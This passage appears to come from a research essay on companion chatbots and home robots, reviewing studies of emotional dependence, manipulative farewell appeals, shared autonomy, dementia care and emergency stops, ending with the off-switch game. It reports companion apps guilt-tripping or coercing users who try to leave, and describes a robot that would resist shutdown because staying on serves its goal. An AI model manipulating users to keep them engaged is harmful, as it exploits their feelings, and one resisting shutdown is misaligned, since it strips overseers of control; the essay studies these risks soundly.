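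*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of their own conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. The share was also above the baseline when users' beliefs actually seemed distorted, but well below it when their value judgements or actions did. Perhaps people notice when they have done something they regret, but not when they have come to believe something false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the study cannot show that the harmful parts caused the positive ratings.

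### Appeals when users say goodbye

Some companion apps already do something like policy B when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest conversations did. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave, and the users who talk to it most are the most likely to say goodbye.

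The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Five of the apps used an emotional appeal or ignored the farewell in 37.4% of cases on average:

| App | Farewells that met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
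| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming that the companion would suffer, and describing the companion as physically restraining the user. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so companion apps need not use them. The audit does not show why the other five did. Their providers may have tuned the apps for engagement, written the appeals into the apps' instructions, or used language models that had learned to imitate clingy characters from fiction.

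To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers assigned the companion's reply at random. When the companion replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent about one message.

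Few people seem to have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other appeals. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. For example, one person offered to come back after eight in the evening when the companion wrote that it had grabbed them by the arm.

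Staying for a minute and a half after one goodbye does not show dependence, and the appeals could drive people away in the long run. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewell exchanges and imagined being the user. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to give up the app. The hint about one more thing did not, although it had kept people longest. These results suggest that a provider tuning its app only to increase the time users stay after a goodbye would find every appeal useful, while one that also counted cancellations would probably drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the hint, which users resent least.

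Guilt explained none of the extra time, but these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of guilt in longer relationships. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that often said they had needs, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him, and she did. When another user complained of being tired of studying, his companion turned the conversation to its own needs. These interviews cannot show how common such behavior is.

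### Four weeks with a chatbot

To show that a system makes people dependent, researchers need to follow them for longer and assign what they use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the team's preregistered questions, which include whether mode and topic affect loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 5 and asked about needing the chatbot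 and about distress at being apart from it.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot longer each day ended up more dependent and lonelier, and spent less time with other people. But the study did not assign how long each person used it, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 after the first week. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

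The differences between the assigned groups were small, and some were unexpected. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet at equal minutes of use, they were less dependent than people who typed. That comparison is hard to interpret because the voice made people talk longer, which could have made them more dependent. Holding minutes constant excludes this effect, but a provider or a regulator would want to know the total effect. Among people who talked for longer, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared.

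The same trial offers a more direct test of whether using a chatbot changes what people want. At the start and end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics, the corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with non-personal topics they were negligible. Because the researchers assigned the topics, the difference between groups is unlikely to reflect who chose to confide in a chatbot.

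This shift in preference is not the same as dependence, because someone can learn that a chatbot is a decent listener without needing it. At equal minutes of use, people with personal topics scored lower on the dependence questionnaire than people with open-ended ones, although their preferences moved further towards AI. Participants were also asked about a hypothetical choice, and nobody checked whom they turned to afterwards. Still, the trial shows that people's preferences changed after about five minutes a day with a chatbot that was not designed as a companion.

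In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship through humour, claims of feeling and signs of personal interest. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made it more formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths of the pattern, from −1 to +1, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

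In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale, but the novelty wore off, and by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Sadness when the conversations ended was six points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster with them, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used these versions were also almost six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's style made no detectable difference to this interest a month later.

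Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting separating from liking, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a formal one, one more person fell into this group. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. Their label for this group, "dependency formation", is too strong, because it depends on whether someone's ratings drifted up or down, which some would have done by chance, and nobody tested whether these people found it hard to stop. Still, the chatbot's behaviour probably caused some of the difference between the assigned groups.

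Engagement, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked when relationship-seeking was moderate, at about +0.5, while the strongest version put people off. A provider that tuned only for how engaging people found the chatbot could therefore unintentionally choose the setting that also made them saddest to leave. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. Relationship-seeking produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health over the month. Memory had almost no effect on most measures, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalisation.

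The researchers fixed the length and number of sessions, so the trial could not show whether stronger wants led to more use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides the best evidence on that question, and it is evidence against the loop. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either with Replika or on word games such as Wordle. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game group had kept playing at some point, but only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. Of the 65 people in the Replika group who answered the follow-up, only six were still using it.

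Daily word games are a demanding comparison, and the follow-up relied on self-reports. But if Replika had been strongly habit-forming for the average person, more than six people should have kept using it. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent on them. Most people in these trials were paid to take part and had not sought a companion. If dependence develops mainly in a lonely minority over many months, such trials would largely miss it.

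### Do lonely people simply use companions more?

A single survey of people who chose to use companion chatbots cannot show whether loneliness led them to the chatbots, the chatbots made them lonelier, or something else, such as a bereavement, caused both. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

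Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. They surveyed people four times (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The claim that disconnected people turn to chatbots therefore has better support than the claim that chatbots isolate people, though both could be true. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

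*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why people left. Those whose lives had improved may have lost interest in both the chatbot and the survey. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

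Companions can also help, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that a chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over a week. Users could still become dependent, since people are more likely to rely on something that makes them feel better. But a lonely person who uses a companion heavily is not necessarily harmed by it.

The reverse explanation does not rule out the loop and could even strengthen it. If lonely people talk to companions more, they supply more of the conversations a provider learns from. A system tuned on total minutes would then adapt mostly to their reactions, even if it had not caused their loneliness to begin with.

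### Replika after the update

Replika's paid version included erotic role-play until the company removed it in early 2023, and some users grieved for it. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the change as a natural experiment because it was sudden and affected every user.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) says that roughly half of Replika's users had designated their companion as a romantic partner and that the company gave no notice of the update. It cites a Harvard Business School working paper, which found that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update. The rise was sudden, so the update probably caused it. But such posts were still rare, even on a forum where unhappy users had good reason to gather. They show that some people were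 badly upset, but they can't be used to estimate what proportion of users depended on the app.

Distress at losing a feature is also only part of dependence, since people protest when they lose things they could live without. The clearer lesson is that once users have learned to want what a system offers, a company that tries to reverse the effect can lose revenue and hurt the people it means to protect. In this case, the company changed its product in a way that was likely to reduce engagement, and its most attached customers objected most strongly. In March 2023 it restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

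### From chatbots to robots

None of the trials described here used a robot, so whether the loop works with one depends on how well each step carries over. Measuring engagement is easy because a home robot can log when its owner speaks to it, picks it up or leaves the room, as the LOVOT study showed with hugs. Tuning a robot is no harder than tuning a chatbot if a language model generates the robot's speech and the provider can update it remotely. The provider's incentive to increase engagement depends on how it charges. A company that sells a robot outright gains little from extra minutes of use, while one that charges a monthly fee loses money when owners lose interest.

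The least certain step is the one from the robot's behaviour to the user's wants. People moved less for Misty at their second meeting, much as people found Kirk's relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over time. But the older people who had lived with RoBoHoN for four months were lonely when researchers took it away. Enthusiasm for a robot may therefore fade while the wish to keep it grows, as with the chatbots. The RoBoHoN study did not compare different robot behaviours, so it cannot show that any particular behaviour increased their loneliness.

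People who talked to ChatGPT were less dependent on it than people who typed, which suggests that speech alone need not make a robot more addictive than a chatbot. Having a body could make dependence either more or less likely. Most robots stay at home, so people who go out get a break from them that they don't get from a phone, but the widow rarely goes out. A robot can also respond before she says goodbye. It can see her reach for her coat, follow her to the door and look sad, and politeness may keep her there longer than it kept people who had only a message on a screen.

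Age is another reason for caution. Participants in the ChatGPT trial were 40 on average, and the older ones tended to be slightly more dependent at the end, though this was only a correlation. To settle whether rewarding engagement makes robot users dependent, researchers would need to give older people the same robot for several months, with its speech tuned either for time spent together or for tasks they had chosen. They would record participants' contact with other people as well as their use of the robot. They would then ask participants to cut down, because usage time alone can't show whether someone enjoys the robot or cannot do without it.

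## Dividing decisions between the user and the robot

A robot's provider has to settle which decisions the robot makes and which the user makes. Roboticists describe this division in levels of autonomy, which range from a person operating the robot directly to the robot acting without asking anyone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) mention two such scales in *Preserving Sense of Agency*. Beer and colleagues rate how far a robot senses, plans and acts by itself. Kim and colleagues look at what the user does both before the robot starts and while it runs, and point out that giving a robot more independence need not take control away from people.

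### One appointment at five levels

Suppose the widow needs a blood test, and her robot can read her calendar and book times at her surgery.

| Level | What the robot does | What she can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Direct operation | Opens the booking page when she asks and enters the time she dictates | Everything, since nothing happens without her |
| Suggesting | Reminds her about the test and reads out three free times | The test, and all three times |
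| Asking for approval | Picks Tuesday at ten and asks whether to book it | That time; if she stays silent, the robot books nothing |
| Acting unless stopped | Says it will book Tuesday at ten in an hour unless she objects | That time, if she hears the message and objects within the hour |
| Acting alone | Books Tuesday at ten and tells her afterwards | Only the result: she can cancel or stay at home |

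The largest step is from asking for approval to acting unless stopped. The robot picks the same time in both cases, and she can say no in both. But if she says nothing because she is asleep, mishears the robot or finds it awkward to contradict, she ends up with no appointment in the first case and an unwanted one in the second. Since people often go along with robots out of politeness, a robot that treats silence as consent will probably make many bookings that its user would not have made.

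Even a robot that only suggests times has some power over the outcome. The user cannot pick a time it never mentioned, and it may sound more hopeful about one time than the others. The levels describe who makes the final decision, but not whether the user has agreed to this kind of influence.

### Which decisions people want to keep

Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019), in *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, tested almost the same appointment scenario with 50 adults aged 19 to 80. Each came to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research and met Sunflower, a wheeled robot with a head, a tray and a tablet. They were asked to imagine they had just returned from Indonesia and needed a blood test for dengue fever. In one version, Sunflower found a free slot and told them it had added the appointment to their calendar. In the other,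 it displayed several slots, let them choose, and asked when they wanted a reminder. The experiment therefore compared acting alone with suggesting, and did not test the two levels in between.

Most participants (84%) preferred to choose the slot themselves, while 12% preferred to leave it to the robot. Some said they felt "infantilised" when the robot chose. The researchers add a practical reason: someone who wanted to keep a day free would have had to enter that in the calendar beforehand.

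People felt differently about biscuits. When Sunflower carried a box of them from the kitchen to the living room, 78% preferred it to find its own way rather than follow spoken commands such as "left" and "stop", although they felt less in control when it did. (One passage in the paper reverses this result, but the abstract and the participants' comments support it.)

The researchers had expected people to want more control over more important tasks, but a task's rated importance did not predict which version people preferred. The appointment and the biscuits both had a median importance rating of 4 out of 5. The biscuits apparently rated that high because a host cannot serve them once they have fallen on the floor. The researchers suggest that physical tasks are tedious to supervise and that people can see whether the robot is succeeding.

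The two tasks also differed in what people controlled. Choosing a slot decided the outcome, while calling out "left" and "right" only decided how the robot reached an outcome everyone had already agreed on. One participant did want a say in the outcome, because he would have liked the biscuits on another table. The voice commands also worked badly, because a hidden experimenter carried them out after a delay and the robot's navigation sometimes turned it left when someone had said "right". People may therefore have preferred an independent robot partly because they disliked these controls.

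### Sharing a single movement

A robot either books an appointment or doesn't, but a person and a robot can share control of a movement at every moment. Someone with weak hands might steer a robot arm towards a cup with a joystick while software corrects her aim. The arms in this research are not social robots, but a home robot that fetches a cup or steadies someone as she walks poses the same problem. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the usual formula:

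executed command = *a* × robot's command + (1 − *a*) × user's command

Here *a* is the robot's share of control, from 0, where the user has full control of the movement, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose the user steers straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and the robot proposes 30 degrees to the right. With *a* = 0.3, the arm moves in a direction 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 0 = 9 degrees to the right. With *a* = 0.8, it moves 24 degrees to the right. Many systems average velocities rather than angles, but the result is almost the same for two directions this close.

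The software usually sets *a* itself, by predicting from the user's movements what she is reaching for and raising *a* as confidence in the prediction grows. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) adds that *a* can also depend on how close the robot is to an obstacle. A correct prediction lets her get her cup with less effort, but if the prediction is wrong and confidence is high, she may be unable to correct the arm. To keep the arm going straight ahead in the example, she would have to steer about 13 degrees to the left when *a* = 0.3. When *a* = 0.8, the formula requires her to steer 120 degrees to the left, which means pulling backwards. If the system averages velocities of equal speed, she cannot keep the arm straight at *a* = 0.8, whichever way she steers.

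*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that limits *a* to 0.8 so that the user always keeps some control, but the example shows that a 20% share can have little effect. Lowering *a* when the user and the robot disagree protects the user better. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns, the person's share grows when their command points away from the robot's, when they push hard, and when the software is unsure. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot that returns control to the person when none of its known goals explains what they are doing. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a system for steering robot arms with brain signals that gives each user a minimum share of control and lets them break free of the robot's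 control when the two strongly disagree.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that averaging the user's path with the robot's can produce an unsafe path even when both are safe. If the user of a powered wheelchair steers 20 degrees to the left of a lamp post and the software steers 20 degrees to the right, averaging the two equally takes her straight into the post, so the wheelchair has to follow one or the other.

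A user may not notice that help has turned into overriding. Collier and colleagues had 24 people, most of them under 30, guide a robot arm to an object in pairs of attempts and say which attempt in each pair had given them more help. Most people thought the two were equal when *a* differed by 0.1, but most answered correctly when it differed by 0.2 or more. Software might therefore raise *a* from 0.3 to 0.8 in five steps, each too small for most people to notice. If the user kept steering straight ahead, the robot arm's direction would shift from 9 degrees to 24. Nobody has tested such a gradual change, and people might well notice where the arm ended up.

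In the same study, people felt less in control as *a* rose, although the arm took shorter paths. The researchers then gave them a dial for setting *a* themselves, which started at 0.5. In two-thirds of the 192 attempts, people did not change the setting during the attempt, and in about half of all attempts the average setting stayed at or near 0.5. Many may have left the dial alone because turning it while steering takes effort. If so, whoever chooses the starting value would decide how much control most users have, even though every user can change it.

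These participants may not have needed the help. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were more satisfied on average when they steered a robot arm manually than when it worked by itself, even though steering took more effort.

### Feeling in control and having it

People can also feel fully in control when they have very little control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 young adults used a joystick to keep an on-screen cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Nobody told them that a computer was correcting the cursor. When the computer removed a third of their error, they felt more in control than with no help. When it removed 80% to 90%, they felt about as much in control as with no help, and they felt less in control only when it removed 95% or more.

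At 90%, the cursor moved only a tenth as far from the centre as the joystick would otherwise have taken it. Participants could hardly have steered it to the edge of the bar, but they had no reason to try, because they and the computer had the same target.

Other experiments also found a gap between how much control people felt and how much they had. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a dot with two keys. When the dot responded slowly, they felt more in control if the computer silently ignored their wrong key presses. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, told people that a moving circle would sometimes stop no matter what they pressed. People still felt more in control of the circle when it flashed after their key press, although the flash gave them no more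 control.

Collier's participants, by contrast, felt less in control as the help increased. They knew about the help and could see the arm leave the direction they had chosen. Knowing about it may not be the main reason for the difference, since *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites evidence that help can strengthen the feeling of control even when people know they are getting it, provided it improves their results. This effect may disappear when people already feel in control without help, as they might when steering an arm towards a can on a table. How much people have to do probably matters too. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator in which a computer took over choosing a new heading, then entering it, then executing it. People's sense of causing the result weakened as they had less to do, whereas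 Ueda's participants kept moving the joystick throughout.

A survey of satisfied users therefore cannot show that they control their robots. A better test is what happens when a user wants something the robot would not have chosen, such as whether Thursday appears in the calendar when the widow asks for it after her robot has proposed Tuesday. Users can also have some control and feel little of it. Collier's arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, even when the software chose the whole direction. Participants could halt it at any moment, yet they reported little sense of agency.

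### Robots that their users program

Yang and colleagues asked which kind of household robot would make people feel most in control. They showed 21 people a video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, and described four versions of it. The user steered one by remote control. Another learned household tasks from the user's demonstrations and then did them by itself. A professional operator steered the third from elsewhere, and the fourth was fully autonomous. Participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer six questions about each version, on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility.

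A statistical model of the answers predicts a rating of 3.4 for the robot that the user steers, 2.5 for the one the user programs and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. From the same figures, the rating for the robot with a professional operator works out to about 1.4. Involving a third party lowered the ratings much more than autonomy did. Yang and colleagues count the manufacturer of the fully autonomous robot as a third party because it writes the program. When a third party decided what the robot did, the ratings were nearly the same whether it used a program or a joystick.

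This explains why the robot that users program did well even though it acts alone. Its user has already decided what it should do and how, so it carries out her decisions rather than a company's. However, participants also read that they could take over this robot with a controller if they disliked what it did. They read nothing similar about the fully autonomous robot, which could also start tasks that nobody had requested. Some of the difference between 2.5 and 1.5 may come from being able to intervene, or from the robot not starting tasks by itself.

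For the robot with a professional operator, scores depended heavily on whether people trusted the operator. The model predicts a score of 2.6 for a user who trusts the operator, about the same as for a robot she programs herself. This helps explain how people feel, but trusting an operator doesn't give a user any more power to correct the operator.

The participants also ranked the four robots for household tasks, and their choices depended on how risky the task was. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, they preferred the two robots that work by themselves. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding the dog, they most often gave first place to the robot they would steer themselves. Some ranked the robot with a professional operator second, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. For making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, most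 wanted to steer the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot came last.

Chanseau and colleagues found no such link with importance, perhaps because dropped biscuits are only a nuisance, while the wrong snack could kill a child. Their participants had also experienced how tedious it is to direct a robot, whereas Yang's only imagined it. Someone recovering from surgery might soon tire of guiding a robot arm to the medicine cupboard. Yang's 21 participants included 18 women, and all were between 18 and 34, so the study provides little evidence about the older people who are meant to use many home robots.

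It also matters who programs the robot. If the widow finds programming difficult and her son teaches the robot her routines, she has a robot under a third party's control, even though it is user-programmed from his point of view. A generative robot could be easier for her to program, since she could tell it never to book anything before ten. But it would follow her rule only as long as the provider's standing instructions allowed it.

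### Operators outside the home

Remote operators are already part of the home robot business. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the humanoid NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators will steer it at first because it cannot yet work fully autonomously. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes capable hands with a sense of touch, but says NEO needs more reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported that the robot was on sale and still worked under an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

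The provider sets rules for thousands of robots, while an operator decides what one robot does in one kitchen and has to see the kitchen to do it. More than a third of Yang's participants raised concerns about security or trust when they considered the plants and the mail. One did not want a stranger seeing packages and perhaps an address. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred that operators see filtered video. Filtering would hide some private details but might also make it harder to tell one medicine bottle from another.

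Having a person in charge also has advantages. An operator may notice that the widow looks ill, or refuse a company instruction that a program would carry out. Operators can feel the guilt and empathy that Scheutz thought robots would lack. But they can also snoop or steal, and an employer can dismiss those who refuse instructions. The widow could hold operators to account more easily if the robot showed when somebody was connected, kept a record of each session that she or her son could read, and let her close off a room or turn an operator away.

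Politeness may also affect how people use such a robot. Some of Yang's participants were reluctant to use a professional operator for trivial jobs because they did not want to waste the operator's time. A user who would send an autonomous robot back for the right cup might accept the wrong one if she knew that a person was steering the robot.

### The HRI Value Compass

The HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass is an online tool that helps designers look for such problems before they build a robot. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale built it from a review of research on social robots in health care, education and private homes (*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, 2025). They narrowed 734 papers to 43, extracted 235 passages that discuss values, and sorted them into topics. Six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology then revised the list in focus groups. The final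 version has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

A designer starts by describing who will use the robot, where, when and why. For each topic, the tool then gives a definition, questions and a list of relevant research. The questions on independence, for example, cover whether the robot helps people do things without human assistance and how this affects their daily lives. At the end, the tool summarizes the designer's answers.

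Independence is one of three topics under agency, which the tool limits to physical freedom. A robot increases independence when it reduces a person's reliance on other people. Dependence covers the risk that the person may come to rely on the robot instead and lose skills such as cooking. One expert wondered whether people might gain new skills in exchange. Control means that the robot never physically constrains or forces its user. By these definitions, a robot that books a blood test without asking would raise a problem of autonomy, the freedom to think and decide without outside influence. It would not violate control, because it does not force the user to go.

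The tool's own page on control, HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, covers a broader range of cases, including small, repeated moments in which a robot weakens someone's ability to decide, such as when a care robot insists on an action. It also reports people's worry that robots will become "bossy" and give instructions that feel directive rather than supportive. A robot can be bossy without blocking a doorway. If it tells the widow every evening to go to bed at nine, she can refuse each time, but she may eventually decide that arguing is not worth the trouble.

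The evidence for the tool is limited. Abbo and colleagues tried it on 20 researchers, who agreed fairly strongly that it made them consider things they had overlooked (4.1 out of 5) but were lukewarm about using it in future (2.9). Nobody tested whether it leads to robots that leave people more control. The reviewed research was mostly Western, and the focus groups did not include any older users or carers. The tool does not rank its values, so when safety conflicts with control, the designer still has to choose between them.

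### A person with dementia at the front door

That conflict is hardest to resolve when a mistake could kill the user and she cannot judge the danger. Suppose the widow develops dementia. At two o'clock on a January morning, she puts on her coat to go to work at an office she left 25 years ago. Her robot could remind her of the time, call her son, go with her, tell her that today is a holiday, block the doorway or lock the door.

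Yang and colleagues mention the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for cases in which a robot acts for a user's benefit but the user may not know or share the aim. According to the HRI Value Compass, participants in studies of care robots accepted repeated reminders to take medicine but rejected physical restraint, even when it was meant to help. Others feared that robot care could leave people confined to their homes. A relative who has searched the streets at night for someone who wandered off might accept more restrictions. The Compass describes a continuing debate about whether added safety justifies limiting people's choices.

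There is a serious argument for locking the door. The widow wants to get to work, and letting her out will not get her there. If she freezes on the way, it is hard to say that the robot respected her wishes. Before she became ill, she might also have wanted someone to stop her in this situation.

But the robot has to tell confused outings from ordinary ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she goes on 30 ordinary outings a month and one confused one, and that the robot recognises 90% of confused outings but mistakes 10% of ordinary ones for confused ones. It would then intervene about 3.9 times a month, and three of those times she would only have been going to the shop or to see a neighbour. If the robot intervenes by calling her son, each mistake takes a few minutes of his time. If it locks the door, it wrongly confines her three times a month, and a locked door could also trap her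 in a fire.

The power to lock her in would also exist during the day. Her son could use it when he was tired of worrying, and so could an intruder who took over the robot. On Pettit's account, she could be dominated even if nobody ever locked her in. Telling her that it is a holiday avoids force, but it is manipulation, even if kindly meant.

It therefore seems best to let the robot call for help without asking her, but not to let it restrain her. While her son or a neighbour is on the way, it can tell her truthfully that it is dark and very cold, offer to put the kettle on, and go with her if she leaves anyway. If nobody can reach her in time, she probably needs a person in the house at night. Some families cannot arrange that, and for them a locked door may be the least bad option. The people responsible for her care should make that decision in advance, with her if she can still take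 part, rather than leave it to the robot on the night.

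## Switching a robot off

However a household divides decisions with its robot, someone has to be able to stop the robot when a decision goes wrong. An off switch is enough only if the robot can stop without hurting anyone, its software has no incentive to prevent the stop, and the person is willing to press it. Engineers, decision theorists and psychologists have studied these conditions mostly separately.

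### Stopping without falling

Safety engineers sort stops into three categories. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped.

A category 0 stop works well for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor and for many social robots. Paro goes still in its owner's lap, and a robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright. The switch can also work regardless of what the software is doing, because it breaks the circuit that feeds the motors.

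A two-legged humanoid needs power to keep its balance. If it loses power in mid-step, it falls, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the button, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out. A 35-kilogram humanoid weighs about as much as a ten-year-old child, and whoever reached for its switch would be standing close by.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid whose emergency stop leaves the motors powered for this reason. The paper tentatively compares this to a Category 1 stop. The certified part of the system is outside the robot, so the certification does not cover what the robot's software does after the stop signal arrives, or whether the power ever goes off. No machinery standard governs how a legged robot should stop.

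Even with the power on, a humanoid may fail to stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop has to run a fallback program that keeps the robot balanced, controls its contact with its surroundings and brings it safely to rest. Whether this succeeds depends on what the robot is doing when someone presses the button. The researchers trained a neural network to predict, while the robot is working, whether the fallback program would succeed if it started at that moment, and demonstrated it on a Unitree G1 humanoid. A robot could use these predictions to avoid postures from which it cannot stop safely, although they hold only for one particular fallback program.

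The drawback of all this is that the stop depends on software. If a fault or an intruder has made the robot dangerous, the fallback program may also fail. It would be safer to run that program on a separate computer that neither the conversation software nor the provider's updates can reach, and to keep a way to cut the power as a backup. Holding still is not always safe either. The widow needs the robot to stay still if she is leaning on its arm on the stairs and has not yet found the banister, but she needs it to let go if its hand has closed too tightly on her wrist.

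Standards for home robots do not yet fully cover machines that balance. The standard in force in June 2026 was *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Its planned replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was then in its final approval phase. The replacement's 2024 draft has clauses on power failure, stopping functions, braking, stability control and mental stress. The draft excludes toys and medical devices, so some companion robots could fall outside it depending on how their makers sell them.

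A separate draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A committee was still reviewing it in June 2026, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For household robots, it refers readers to the service robot standard. Engineers planning future rules see balance as a major problem. The two longest chapters of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) are on stability and human-robot interaction.

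### The off-switch game

When stopping a robot depends partly on its software, the software's objective can affect whether the robot stops. A robot could try to prevent people from switching it off even if it had no fear of death. If its goal is to fetch coffee, staying on serves that goal because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The same is true of almost any other goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out what kind of goal would lead a robot to leave its off switch working.

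In their game, the robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once represents anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the switch.

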